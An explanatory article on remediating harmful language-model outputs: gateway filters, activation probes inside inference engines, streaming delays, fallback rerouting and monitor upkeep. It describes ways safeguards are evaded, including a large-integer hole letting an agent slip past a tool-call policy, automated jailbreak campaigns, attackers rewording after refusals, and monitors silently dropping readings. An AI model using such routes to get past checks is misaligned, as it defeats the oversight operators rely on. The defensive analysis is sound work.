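# Where to act on harmful AI outputs: inside the serving environment or through an external responder

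## What remediation is and where it can run

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually run other software alongside them to catch harmful prompts and answers. This software might flag a user who wants help writing ransomware, or an answer that has begun to list the steps for making a nerve agent. Remediation is the separate step of acting on the flag, in which a component or a person stops the answer, alters it, holds it back or cuts off the user.

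Remediation can happen in several places. The program that runs the model can stop an answer mid-sentence. A gateway, a proxy that carries all requests to the model and all its answers, can drop or rewrite text. These programs and the machines they run on make up the serving environment. A monitoring service, which often belongs to another company, receives the text and returns a verdict on it. External responders are account-enforcement systems, security teams and anyone else outside the serving environment who acts on an alert. Where remediation happens affects how much harmful text gets out before the remedy takes effect, and determines which parties must trust each other with the text and with the power to cut it off.

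### The path of one request

When a customer types a question into a company's support chatbot, the company's application adds its own instructions and sends the whole text, called the prompt, over the network to the gateway. A filter can already act at this point. For example, Google Cloud's Model Armor plugs into the gateway and blocks malicious prompts before they use time on AI chips, without requiring developers to change the application's code.

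The inference engine, the program that runs the model on the hardware, sits behind the gateway. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it. The operator can therefore send the answer whole or in pieces. By default, OpenAI's programming interface sends the entire output in one response, but a developer can switch on streaming to send small pieces of text as the model produces them. Streaming makes long answers feel much faster, but the user starts reading before the answer is complete. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores it offers arrive only after the full output is available, which is too late to keep any streamed text from the user.

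A detector, the component that judges whether text is harmful, can sit almost anywhere along this path. It may be a list of banned phrases, a small classifier, a second language model that reads the text, or an activation probe, which reads the model's internal numerical states during generation. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes up to three stages of checks around a single model call. "Preflight" checks run before the model starts, "input" checks run in parallel with it, and "output" checks run on the text it produces. A preflight check can save all the compute needed to generate an answer. An input check adds less delay, but it can't save all of that compute because the model is already running.

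An agent, a program in which a language model chooses what to do next, can output tool calls as well as text. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, describes a tool call as the name of a tool plus its arguments, such as a search text and a limit on the number of results. Other software then carries it out. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a sent email can't be unsent and a deleted file may be unrecoverable, so the time to check a tool call is before it runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, recommends putting the check right next to the tool that has the side effect. In a chain of several agents, OpenAI's input checks run only for the first agent and its output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer, so both can miss a tool call made in the middle.

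### Detecting, deciding and enforcing

People often use "guardrail" for a system that does three separate jobs. Detection produces a judgment, such as a score of 0.93 for "dangerous chemistry". Deciding means applying the operator's policy to that judgment. At 0.93, a homework helper might stop the answer, while a toxicology laboratory might log it and let it continue. Enforcement means closing the connection or dropping the text, and the component that can do this is the enforcement point.

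Computer security has long separated deciding what to do from carrying it out. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy decision point, which computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point, which carries them out. NIST divides the decision point into an engine that decides and an administrator that sends the enforcement point the command to open or cut the communications path. The closest equivalent to a detector is the policy information point, which supplies telemetry and other information for the decision. The match is loose because NIST's terms come from access control, where the typical question is whether an employee may open a file, and a staff number is much more reliable information than a classifier's prediction about a half-finished paragraph.

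A configuration page from agentgateway, a gateway product for AI traffic, describes a setup in which detection and remediation run in different places. The gateway can send prompts and answers to Bedrock Guardrails, a detector that Amazon runs as a cloud service, and get a verdict back. A setting in the gateway's configuration then determines what happens to flagged content. With "reject", the default, the gateway blocks it; with "audit", the gateway records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged. Changing the setting from "reject" to "audit" therefore stops the blocking without affecting how well the detector works.

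Enforcement can also go wrong when the decision is right. Shaw tested Oathpost, Shaw's own system for checking agents' tool calls, in which a single decision point serves four enforcement places: a wrapper inside the agent's code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Each run made 1,865 comparisons between the wrapper and the other three, using the test cases each could carry, and the results matched with one exception, which involved very large integers. If the policy caps a search at 100 results and a call asks for 10^30, the wrapper, gateway and proxy pass the call to the decision point, which denies it. The hook could not encode an integer that large (the problem starts at 2^53), so it never contacted the decision point. Depending on a setting, it either refused the call without recording a decision,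 or did not stop the call and only added one to a counter. These were synthetic cases on one system, so the rate means little for other products. But this kind of fault seems general, and it could let an agent get past a correct policy by writing one large number.

Where enforcement runs also limits which rules an operator can apply. In Oathpost, the wrapper receives every argument of a call but not the network destination, while the proxy receives the destination and the request body but not the tool's definition.

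*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that one component should make all the decisions and the existing infrastructure should only carry them out. In the paper's example, an agent schedules something and notifies people. Under the usual arrangement, that one action can trigger four independent decisions, at the firewall, the identity provider, the device check and the data classification gate, each based on partial context. The argument about context is sound, but a mistake in the single decision point spreads to every place that relies on it, a failure that Shaw lists as "shared error". Oathpost guards against this by running two implementations of the policy and returning no decision when they disagree. When Shaw planted small faults in those implementations, the test cases missed 25% of the altered versions that loaded, although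 some of the alterations may not have changed the behavior.

### The remedies

HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI models, holds a US patent that lists most of the remedies in use. The patent, *Generative AI model protection using sidecars* (No. 12,229,265), was filed on August 1, 2024, and granted on February 18, 2025.

Blocking keeps a prompt from reaching the model or an answer from reaching the user. For example, when a user asks for working ransomware, the gateway returns a refusal instead of an answer. Blocking a tool call doesn't have to end the agent's work. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library rejects the offending call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user, while a stricter setting halts the run.

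Modifying means changing part of the text and letting the rest through. If an answer about a bill contains another customer's card number, the gateway can replace the digits with asterisks. Shaw's system can remove an access key from a tool call before the call goes out. The patent also describes deleting only the malicious part of a prompt. This has an advantage over a plain refusal, because the attacker still gets an answer and may not realize that anyone noticed.

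Quarantining means isolating content, a session or an account until a further decision releases or removes it. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a support agent that is about to cancel a customer's order. The software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and after a person approves or rejects the cancellation, the run resumes from its saved state. That state can be stored if the reviewer is slow.

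Rerouting sends a request elsewhere, usually to a model that the operator considers safer for it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, falls back to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this fallback on 2% of the tasks in its GDPval-AA test, and Anthropic says it happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Neither figure measures how many of the rerouted requests were harmful.

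Suspension acts on the requester, for example by cutting off an account whose last thirty prompts all sought malware. The patent proposes blocking the requester's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Because many people can share one address, HiddenLayer's *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, a sibling patent, suggests combining it with the MAC address, which identifies the network hardware, or ending the session as well. MAC addresses normally do not travel beyond the local network, so a public service would have to rely on the session or the account.

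An alert notifies a person or another system. For example, when a detector flags a question about a school's security patrols, an analyst on duty gets a message. An alert alone doesn't stop the output, and the user may have the whole answer by the time the analyst opens the message.

The choice of remedy limits where it can run. Blocking, modifying, quarantining or rerouting text requires an enforcement point that is on the text's path and acts before delivery. A responder outside that path can still suspend an account or receive an alert.

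### The arrangements in HiddenLayer's patent

The patent sorts its designs by where two components run. An "analysis engine" is the detector, and a "remediation engine" selects and starts the remedy. Either can run in the "model environment", which corresponds to the serving environment, or in a separate "monitoring environment", which corresponds to a monitoring service. Remedies can also come from "external remediation resources", computers or processes that block a user's future requests or close off the affected system for a time. Ten drawings combine these options:

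| Where analysis runs | Remedy in model environment | Remedy in monitoring environment | Remedy in both | Remedy from external resources | Remedy in model environment and from external resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model environment | Fig. 9 | – | Fig. 6 | Fig. 10 | – |
| Monitoring environment | – | Fig. 1 | – | Fig. 2 | – |
| Both | Fig. 5 | Fig. 3 | Fig. 4 | Fig. 8 | Fig. 7 |

Half of the drawings put analysis in both environments, so that a light local model can screen everything and pass on the cases that need heavier analysis. The columns are less distinct than they look, because a remedy that starts in the monitoring environment often ends somewhere else. For example, the remote remediation engine decides to block a prompt and sends a message to a proxy between the users and the model, which enforces the decision. If the proxy doesn't receive the message or doesn't act on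 it, the prompt goes through. The table has no entry for remote analysis with only a local remedy, though one might expect that design to be popular. The pairing of agentgateway with Amazon's detector is close to that design.

The claims, the part of a patent that sets its legal scope, are narrower than the drawings. Each independent claim requires a second generative model, the "sidecar" of the title, because a company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes may weaken the model's trained refusals, while an untuned copy may still refuse. The software sends the prompt to both models and treats a refusal from the untuned copy as a warning. The sibling patent has the same ten drawings but uses an ordinary classifier as the detector. The classifier's result goes to a "consuming application or process" that allows, blocks, flags or modifies the prompt.

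Patents describe possible designs but do not show that they work. This one reports no detection rates or delays for any of the ten arrangements, so it is useful here only as an overview of the options.

### Checks that wait and checks that do not

A synchronous check must finish before the text or action goes ahead, while an asynchronous check runs alongside it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* documents both for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. In synchronous mode, the default, the service buffers one or more chunks of the answer and scans them before sending them, which delays the text. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately, scans in the background, and blocks later chunks if it finds a problem. AWS credits synchronous mode with "better accuracy" because every chunk is scanned before delivery. This reduces the user's exposure to harmful text but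 does not make the detector better at identifying it. Asynchronous mode also does not support masking sensitive information, presumably because the service cannot mask what the user has already received.

Asynchronous checks can do different things in different systems. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library for running activation probes in which an inline probe can abort the answer, but an asynchronous one only observes and reports. Amazon's asynchronous check, by contrast, can cut off the rest of the answer.

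A sidecar can also run in parallel with the main model. In one of the patent's claims, both models process the same prompt, and the user receives the main model's answer only if the sidecar raises no alarm. The check is still synchronous for the user, because delivery waits for the verdict. For a tool call, a parallel check can be too late, because the agent may act before the verdict arrives. OpenAI's guide recommends a blocking check when starting the main agent is too costly or risky, and a parallel one when speed matters more than avoiding some wasted work.

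Checks can also time out or crash. A system fails open if it lets traffic through when it cannot complete a check, and fails closed if it stops the traffic. If a support chatbot's monitor goes down, failing closed means no user gets an answer, while failing open means the chatbot also answers harmful requests, such as questions about nerve agents. Product labels are an unreliable guide to this behavior. For example, the "Fail-Safe Mode" in OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open.

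### A hypothetical answer for comparing designs

Suppose a model produces an 800-token answer at a steady 80 tokens a second, and the service streams it. The whole answer takes 10 seconds. The first 200 tokens are harmless, but 2.5 seconds in, the answer turns harmful and stays harmful to the end, so the operator would want to stop the remaining 600 tokens.

The speed of 80 tokens a second is realistic, if a little fast for the largest models. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 62.2 for the model in its title, and Artificial Analysis measured 54 for the fastest setting of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A slower model gives a detector more time. At 54 tokens a second, the hypothetical answer would turn harmful after 3.7 seconds, and each second of delay would release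 54 tokens instead of 80.

If text reaches the user as soon as the model produces it, and a stop takes effect *s* seconds after the answer begins, the number of harmful tokens that get out is

80 × (*s* − 2.5),

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 600. A stop at 3.5 seconds lets 80 harmful tokens through, around 60 English words. For a recipe or a password, that could be all the user needs.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a dilemma for operators who check only finished answers. If the service shows the text at once, all 600 harmful tokens are on the screen before the check begins. If it holds the text until the check is done, none get out, but every user with an 800-token answer, harmless or not, sees an empty screen for 10 seconds plus the time of the check. The paper proposes a monitor that checks the answer as it streams and ends it when the number of harmful tokens reaches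 a preset threshold. The monitor performed nearly as well as detectors that process whole answers, after processing on average only the first 18% of the tokens. That average cannot be applied to an answer that turns harmful late, because 18% of the hypothetical answer is token 144, where the text is still harmless. The threshold also lets some harmful text through unless another component holds it back. With a threshold of 20 tokens, a quarter of a second of harmful text would already be out even if the stop were instantaneous.

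## Stopping generation inside the inference engine

The inference engine can stop a harmful answer by not computing the next token. To stop it in time, the engine needs an updated harm assessment every few tokens. Having a second language model reread the text that often would be slow and take a lot of compute. Activation probes need little enough compute to run on every token because they reuse activations the model has already computed.

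### From internal states to a harm score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, a long list of numbers called the residual stream represents the token, and each layer adds its results to that list. These numbers hold information that the text doesn't show. For example, probes trained on them can detect whether a model treats a statement as true.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which the company Reflection AI built to catch people using its Beam model for hacking. The probe takes the 5,120 numbers that enter layer 26 of Beam and condenses them to 64. A small recurrent network combines these with a running memory of the conversation and outputs a new list of numbers, *u*. The last step turns *u* into a harm score between 0 and 1:

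p = σ(wᵀu + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, both learned during training. The term wᵀu is the sum of the numbers in *u*, each multiplied by its weight. The score is 0.5 when the total, *s*, is 0, about 0.95 when *s* is 3, and about 0.05 when *s* is −3. The simplest probes, called linear probes, apply this formula directly to the residual stream, without the condensing or the memory.

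The engine stops generating when the probe's score reaches a set threshold. Operators usually pick the threshold by running the probe on text they know to be harmless and accepting some rate of false alarms, such as 1% or 5%. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also interrupts more harmless users. The Iris probe has one threshold for what users ask and another for what the model does, because harmless text scores differently in the two roles.

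Alfano and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 688,000 operations per token. Beam uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token, which comes to about 46 billion operations by the common rule of thumb of two per active parameter. The probe therefore adds about one part in 67,000 to Beam's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Google has used misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, although *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing designs handle the shift from short to long inputs poorly.

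### Inline and asynchronous probes

Undercurrent, the open-source library that Khatri presents, runs such probes on live traffic. It includes no trained probes, so operators supply their own and specify in a configuration file which layers and token positions each probe reads. In one of Khatri's examples, a "guard" reads layer 16 at the last token of the prompt and can stop the request. A "monitor" reads layers 4, 8 and 12 at every second token of the answer and can't stop anything.

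When the model reaches layer 16, a hook (a piece of code attached to the layer) copies the numbers the guard needs from the GPU to main memory. A router then sends them to a copy of the probe used only for this request, so one user's data can't leak into another user's score. The guard is an inline probe, so generation waits until it returns "continue", "flag" or "abort". The monitor is asynchronous, so the router puts the monitor's numbers in a queue and the model keeps generating.

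Khatri gives a formula for the time that inline probes add to each step of generation:

added time ≈ Σ *m* × (*t*_c + *t*_p)

The sum runs over the inline probes. For each probe, *m* is the number of layer-and-token combinations it reads in that step, *t*_c is the time to copy the numbers for one combination, and *t*_p is the time the probe takes to score them. The time the probes add therefore grows with the number of combinations they read and doesn't depend on the size of the model.

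Khatri measured this overhead on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, running on a laptop processor. A probe that did one simple calculation took about 24 microseconds per reading. A small neural network, which needs roughly as much computation as a trained classifier, took about 160 microseconds. Eight of those networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. The effect on overall speed was too small to detect. Every setup came within 7% of the speed without probes, which itself varied by 5% between runs, and some setups were nominally faster.

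These results don't carry over to a production service. At the 80 tokens a second of the hypothetical answer, a step lasts 12.5 milliseconds, and the same 1.28 milliseconds would take up about a tenth of it. Khatri makes no claim about overhead on GPUs. *vLLM-Lens*, which presents an interpretability tool for the vLLM engine, reports a GPU test in which reading one layer for every token made a 30-billion-parameter model about 20% slower. The tool copies out the numbers it reads so that researchers can study them, and a probe that scored them on the GPU could avoid some of that copying.

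An asynchronous probe adds no wait unless it falls behind. Its queue holds 32 readings by default, and the operator chooses what happens when the queue is full. The library can drop the oldest reading, drop the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested all three with a deliberately slow probe that needed 100 milliseconds per reading, about twice as long as the model needed per token:

| When the queue is full | Readings scored, of 1,008 | Median time to the last token |
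|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | 479 | 2.67 s |
| Drop the newest | 503 | 2.69 s |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 5.96 s |

Without any probe, the median was 2.96 seconds, so the two dropping rules did not slow the answer. But they lost about half of the readings, so a log could show no alerts because the harmful part was in the half the probe never scored. Undercurrent counts the drops, so an operator can check how many readings were lost. The third rule makes users wait as they would for an inline probe, and the probe still can't stop the answer. Khatri suggests this rule for offline evaluation and data collection.

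Khatri also trained a linear probe on 1,400 online comments and used it as an inline guard on GPT-2. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and the model answered it. An insult scored 0.991, and generation stopped after a single token, a line break. This shows the mechanism works from end to end. The probe was mediocre at detection, and Khatri says it should not count as a detector.

### Sharing one engine between many users

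Inference engines usually serve several users at once. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes continuous batching, in which the engine assembles a new batch for every pass through the model. The batch is a table with one row per token, shared by different users. Suppose Ana has just sent a 300-token prompt while Ben and Carla are partway through their answers. Ana's prompt might fill rows 0 to 299, with Ben's current token in row 300 and Carla's in row 301. In the next pass, Ana needs only one row, for the first token of her answer. If Ben's answer has ended, Carla moves up to row 1.

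The user whose token a probe scores at row 300 can therefore change from pass to pass, and matching a token to the wrong user could end Carla's harmless answer because of something Ben wrote. Undercurrent works out which rows belong to which user again in every pass. It gets the ordered list of requests from the engine's scheduler, with the number of tokens each has in this pass and the number already processed. It then counts off the rows to find each token's user and its position in that user's conversation.

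All the rows in a batch go through each layer together, so a pause for one delays them all. If 64 users share a batch and the engine waits 50 milliseconds for a verdict on one answer, all 64 answers are delayed by 50 milliseconds, or four tokens each at 80 tokens a second. Khatri's library can cap the wait, but a capped wait still delays the whole batch.

Generation continues briefly after the decision to stop it, because vLLM schedules a whole pass before it checks whether anyone has aborted a request. Khatri expects at least one more token after the pass that triggered the abort, and a few more under heavy load. In some setups the engine runs in a separate process from the router, so the router has to collect the readings after each pass, which can add another pass of delay.

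Engines also save time by recording the GPU's operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying them without involving the main processor. Undercurrent's hooks are ordinary Python code, which a replay skips, so the library needs vLLM to run without CUDA graphs. Other tools build the reading step into the graph. IBM's plug-in for vLLM does this, and Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that it slows generation only slightly. Blum and colleagues do the same in OrigaMI and report negligible overhead for ten programs on four models.

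OrigaMI can also change an answer instead of stopping it. In one example, a program compares the internal state at layer 12 with a pattern for requests the model should refuse. If they match closely enough, it adds a "refusal" direction to the states at layers 15 to 23. This happens within a single pass, so the correction affects the token the model is currently computing, and the engine doesn't need to abort anything. The speed of the correction doesn't indicate how reliably it produces a proper refusal.

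### How well the Iris probe works

A fast stop is only useful if the probe is right often enough. The Iris study provides detailed evidence on the probe's accuracy. Reflection AI had a language model divide recorded agent sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and label each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions. The probe was trained on about a million labeled chunks and tested on 6,282 other sessions, which contained 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones.

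Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds so that it would flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set. The best of three text monitors, a large language model called Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. In one session, a user presented a destructive job as routine "billing offboarding" and told the agent to overwrite a database with random bytes. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3 flagged neither, because it gave them harm scores of 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73.

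The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that got a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. The probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. The two were close at detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's advantage is in locating the harm, which an operator needs to do to stop an answer at the right moment. On a separate test with single requests instead of long sessions, the probe caught slightly more than Kimi K3 but raised about twice as many false alarms.

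When each flag cuts off an answer, a false alarm interrupts a user for no reason. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless test sessions, which Alfano and colleagues had chosen to be challenging. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, or about 18. Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions, flagged one of the 3,217.

In 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the probe raised its first alert during the first harmful chunk, and in 279 it did so earlier. It alerted only after that chunk in 795 sessions, more than a quarter, and never alerted in 168. A late alert doesn't always mean the model had already given harmful help, because the first harmful chunk could be a user's request. Still, the probe would often fail to stop a harmful answer at its start.

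The study also measured how much the probe slowed generation. Beam ran on four Nvidia GPUs in the SGLang engine, and no token reached the user until the probe had scored it. With a fifth GPU just for the probe, total output at 64 concurrent users fell by 0.6%, although output per GPU fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The median response took 3.16 seconds without the probe, 3.50 with the extra GPU and 3.72 with a shared one. These increases are far larger than one part in 67,000 because the probe adds waiting and scheduling time as well as arithmetic.

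Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, tried 15,507 times to get Beam to do one of 88 forbidden things and succeeded 1,282 times (8.27%). Alfano and colleagues then replayed the successful attacks through the probe, which flagged all but 87. That would lower the success rate to 0.56%, the most impressive number in the study, but it should be interpreted with some care.

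This calculation counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the end of the response. An alert on the last token would count, even though a user watching the text stream in would already have read nearly all of the response. This has little effect here because the probe flagged 1,171 attacks before the answer began and only 24 during it. If all 24 alerts had come too late, the success rate would be 0.72%.

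I'd worry more about the lack of feedback, if

Stopping an answer midway shows an attacker that the request set off an alert, so they can keep rewording it until one version gets through. Shade didn't have this feedback because it attacked Beam without the probe. Even so, for 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviors, at least one successful attack would not have set off an alert.

### Timing the hypothetical answer

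In the hypothetical 800-token answer, the harm begins at token 201, and the engine computes a token every 12.5 milliseconds. Suppose an inline probe on vLLM flags the first harmful token. The engine produces the internal state for token 201 only when it feeds that token back into the model to compute token 202, and by then a streaming service has already sent token 201. The pass that triggers the alert still produces token 202, and vLLM computes at least one more token before it stops. If it computes only one more, three harmful tokens are released, and the stop takes effect about 2.54 seconds after the answer begins.

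If the service holds each token until its score arrives, as in Reflection AI's tests, no harmful tokens reach the user, but every token arrives at least one pass late.

Flagging the first harmful token is optimistic, because a single word is rarely enough to tell a dangerous instruction from a harmless one. If the score reaches the threshold only at the 20th harmful token, the numbers change:

| Setup | Flag at the 1st harmful token | Flag at the 20th harmful token |
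|---|---|---|
| Inline probe, tokens sent at once | 3 harmful tokens get out | 22 |
| Inline probe, tokens held until scored | 0 | 19 |
| Asynchronous probe that only observes | 600 | 600 |

Holding the tokens reduces the number released by only three in either case. Most of the exposure comes from the time the score takes to reach the threshold, which a faster engine can't shorten. If the probe misses the harm, every setup releases all 600 tokens.

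A delay in stopping generation matters less for agents. If the 600 harmful tokens were a script that the agent was about to run, stopping after 22 tokens would be as good as stopping after three, because nothing runs until the tool call is complete. An example probe in vLLM Hook works before the agent writes anything, estimating whether the agent's next action will follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output.

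### Keeping a probe working

A probe fits one particular model, and operators change their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then changed the models without retraining the probes. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. When the model's weights were stored with less precision, a common way to save memory, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and probes for personal information were affected most.

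In a follow-up test, Duan repaired the damaged probe in all 111 cases, without new labels, by learning how the old model's internal states map onto the new one's. But a probe that stops answers at a fixed threshold needs more than a good ranking. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays perfect while many harmless prompts cross the threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this with public model updates. They set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed while they swapped in the updated models. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main cases. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. For a service with 100,000 harmless prompts a day, the worst case would mean about 15,000 wrongful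 stops a day instead of 1,000, and checking the AUC would not reveal the problem.

The operator can fix this fairly easily by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This brought false alarms back to the target in all nine cases from the first phase of the study. The stored prompts need protection, though, because with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, roughly the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim used a set in which 1% of the prompts were harmful and had very high scores, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

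The code around the probe needs upkeep too. Ko and colleagues note that vLLM on its own offers no access to the internal states, so each tool needs its own method of reading them. Undercurrent depends on undocumented parts of vLLM and supports only one minor version, 0.28. By default it forces vLLM to use the "V1" model runner, the component that executes each pass, while the current vLLM Hook requires "V2". Small differences inside the engine can also make a probe's scores wrong without causing an error. For Llama-type models, vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts until the next layer, so a simple hook would pick up only one part and the probe would score incomplete data. Khatri guards against this by comparing the readings with those from a second engine before each release.

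All of this requires the operator to run the model. A company that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through an API receives text but not the models' internal states, so it can't add its own probe.

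## Blocking, rewriting and holding back text at a gateway

A gateway works on text alone, so a company can put one in front of a model it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic. The gateway can refuse a prompt without running the model, remove part of the prompt, replace an answer, hold a conversation until a person has reviewed it, or send the request to a weaker model. An activation probe can't do any of this by itself. It produces no score until the model starts processing the prompt, and that score can be used only to stop or steer that model's answer.

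### What a false alarm costs the user

These remedies differ most in how they affect a harmless user whom the detector flags by mistake. Suppose a nurse asks how much of a common painkiller would poison a small child. If the gateway refuses the prompt, she gets no answer, but she knows immediately that it was refused and can reword the question.

The refusal may also cost money. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, customers of its Azure cloud pay for the evaluation of a refused prompt. If the filter cuts off an answer, they pay for the prompt and every token the model generated before the cut. Anthropic charges more selectively, according to its *Refusals and fallback*. A refusal before any output is free if the classifier flagged suspected hacking, but Anthropic bills it like any other request if the classifier flagged suspected dangerous biology, work on a competing model or an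 attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic wants the charge to deter people who try to get around its safeguards at scale, and applies it only in categories where it measures few false alarms.

A refusal can also damage the rest of the conversation. After a classifier cuts off an answer in Anthropic's API, the application has to remove or reword the message that caused it, or the API will keep refusing. The sample code in *Handle streaming refusals* deletes the whole conversation, so if the nurse had spent forty messages describing her ward's procedures, she would have to start again.

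Removing part of the text harms the user less than blocking all of it, as long as the removed part didn't matter. A customer who asks why a shop charged her card twice loses nothing when the gateway masks the card number in her message. But if she asks whether she has mistyped the number, the model can't help her, and she won't know why unless the gateway tells her about the change. Replacing a whole answer without telling the user causes the same problem on a larger scale.

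Holding a conversation for review delays the user and takes away some privacy, because a stranger reads it. A twenty-minute wait may not matter for a report due next week, but for the nurse it's about as bad as a refusal. Review is also expensive for the operator. If a service handles a million conversations a day and holds 1% of them, and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 500 hours a day, which requires more than 60 full-time reviewers. Holds therefore suit rare, high-stakes cases.

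### Sending the request to a weaker model

Rerouting is meant to make false alarms less disruptive by still giving the user an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. The idea is that Opus 4.8 can still help with most things but lacks the skills that make Fable 5 dangerous.

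Because the penalty was mild, Anthropic could set the classifiers to react to far more requests than the ones it feared. It calls the extra requests a "safety margin" and blocks them even though it knows they are probably harmless. In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

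Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, so Anthropic came to regard most of the original ones as unnecessary. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, although Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally reacts to them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, whose answers can be little more useful to a drug developer than a refusal. Anthropic concedes that this routing makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

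Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic restored it on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, rerouting those requests to Opus 4.8 protects no one unless Opus has its own safeguards against them, because rerouting alone prevents only harm that requires the stronger model.

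The API switches to the fallback model automatically only if the developer has turned on that feature, which is in beta. Otherwise, the developer receives a refusal. If the classifier raises a flag before any output, the fallback model starts from the prompt, and the user's wait for the first word includes the time spent on the refused attempt. If the flag comes partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already sent, and the API withdraws none of it. In the hypothetical answer, if the flag came at token 220, the weaker model would take over after 20 harmful tokens, with those tokens in its context. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts over.

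The API also stores a record, for about an hour, of which model took over a conversation, and usually sends later messages straight to that model. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably refuse again. But one false alarm can leave a user with the weaker model for the rest of the conversation, even if every later message is harmless. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user still gets a refusal.

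Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users couldn't see, which applied to people who might be using it to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic said Fable 5 would keep answering them, but "prompt modification", changes to its internal states, or light retraining would make it less effective (quoted in Willison, 2026). Of these methods, a gateway could use only prompt modification, since the others act on the model itself. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

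A day after the launch, following complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too (Fortune, 2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It still called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". The argument about probing is reasonable, but a false alarm is much worse for a user who doesn't know about it. A student whose training code came out subtly worse might spend weeks looking for the mistake in her own work.

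### Holding text back or sending it at once

When the detector flags a prompt, the gateway has time to choose among all these remedies. Once an answer is streaming, the gateway must either hold or send text that the detector hasn't checked yet. Buffered release holds each chunk until the detector has checked it, as in the synchronous mode of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Immediate release sends the text at once and cuts the answer off if the detector later flags the text, as in the asynchronous mode.

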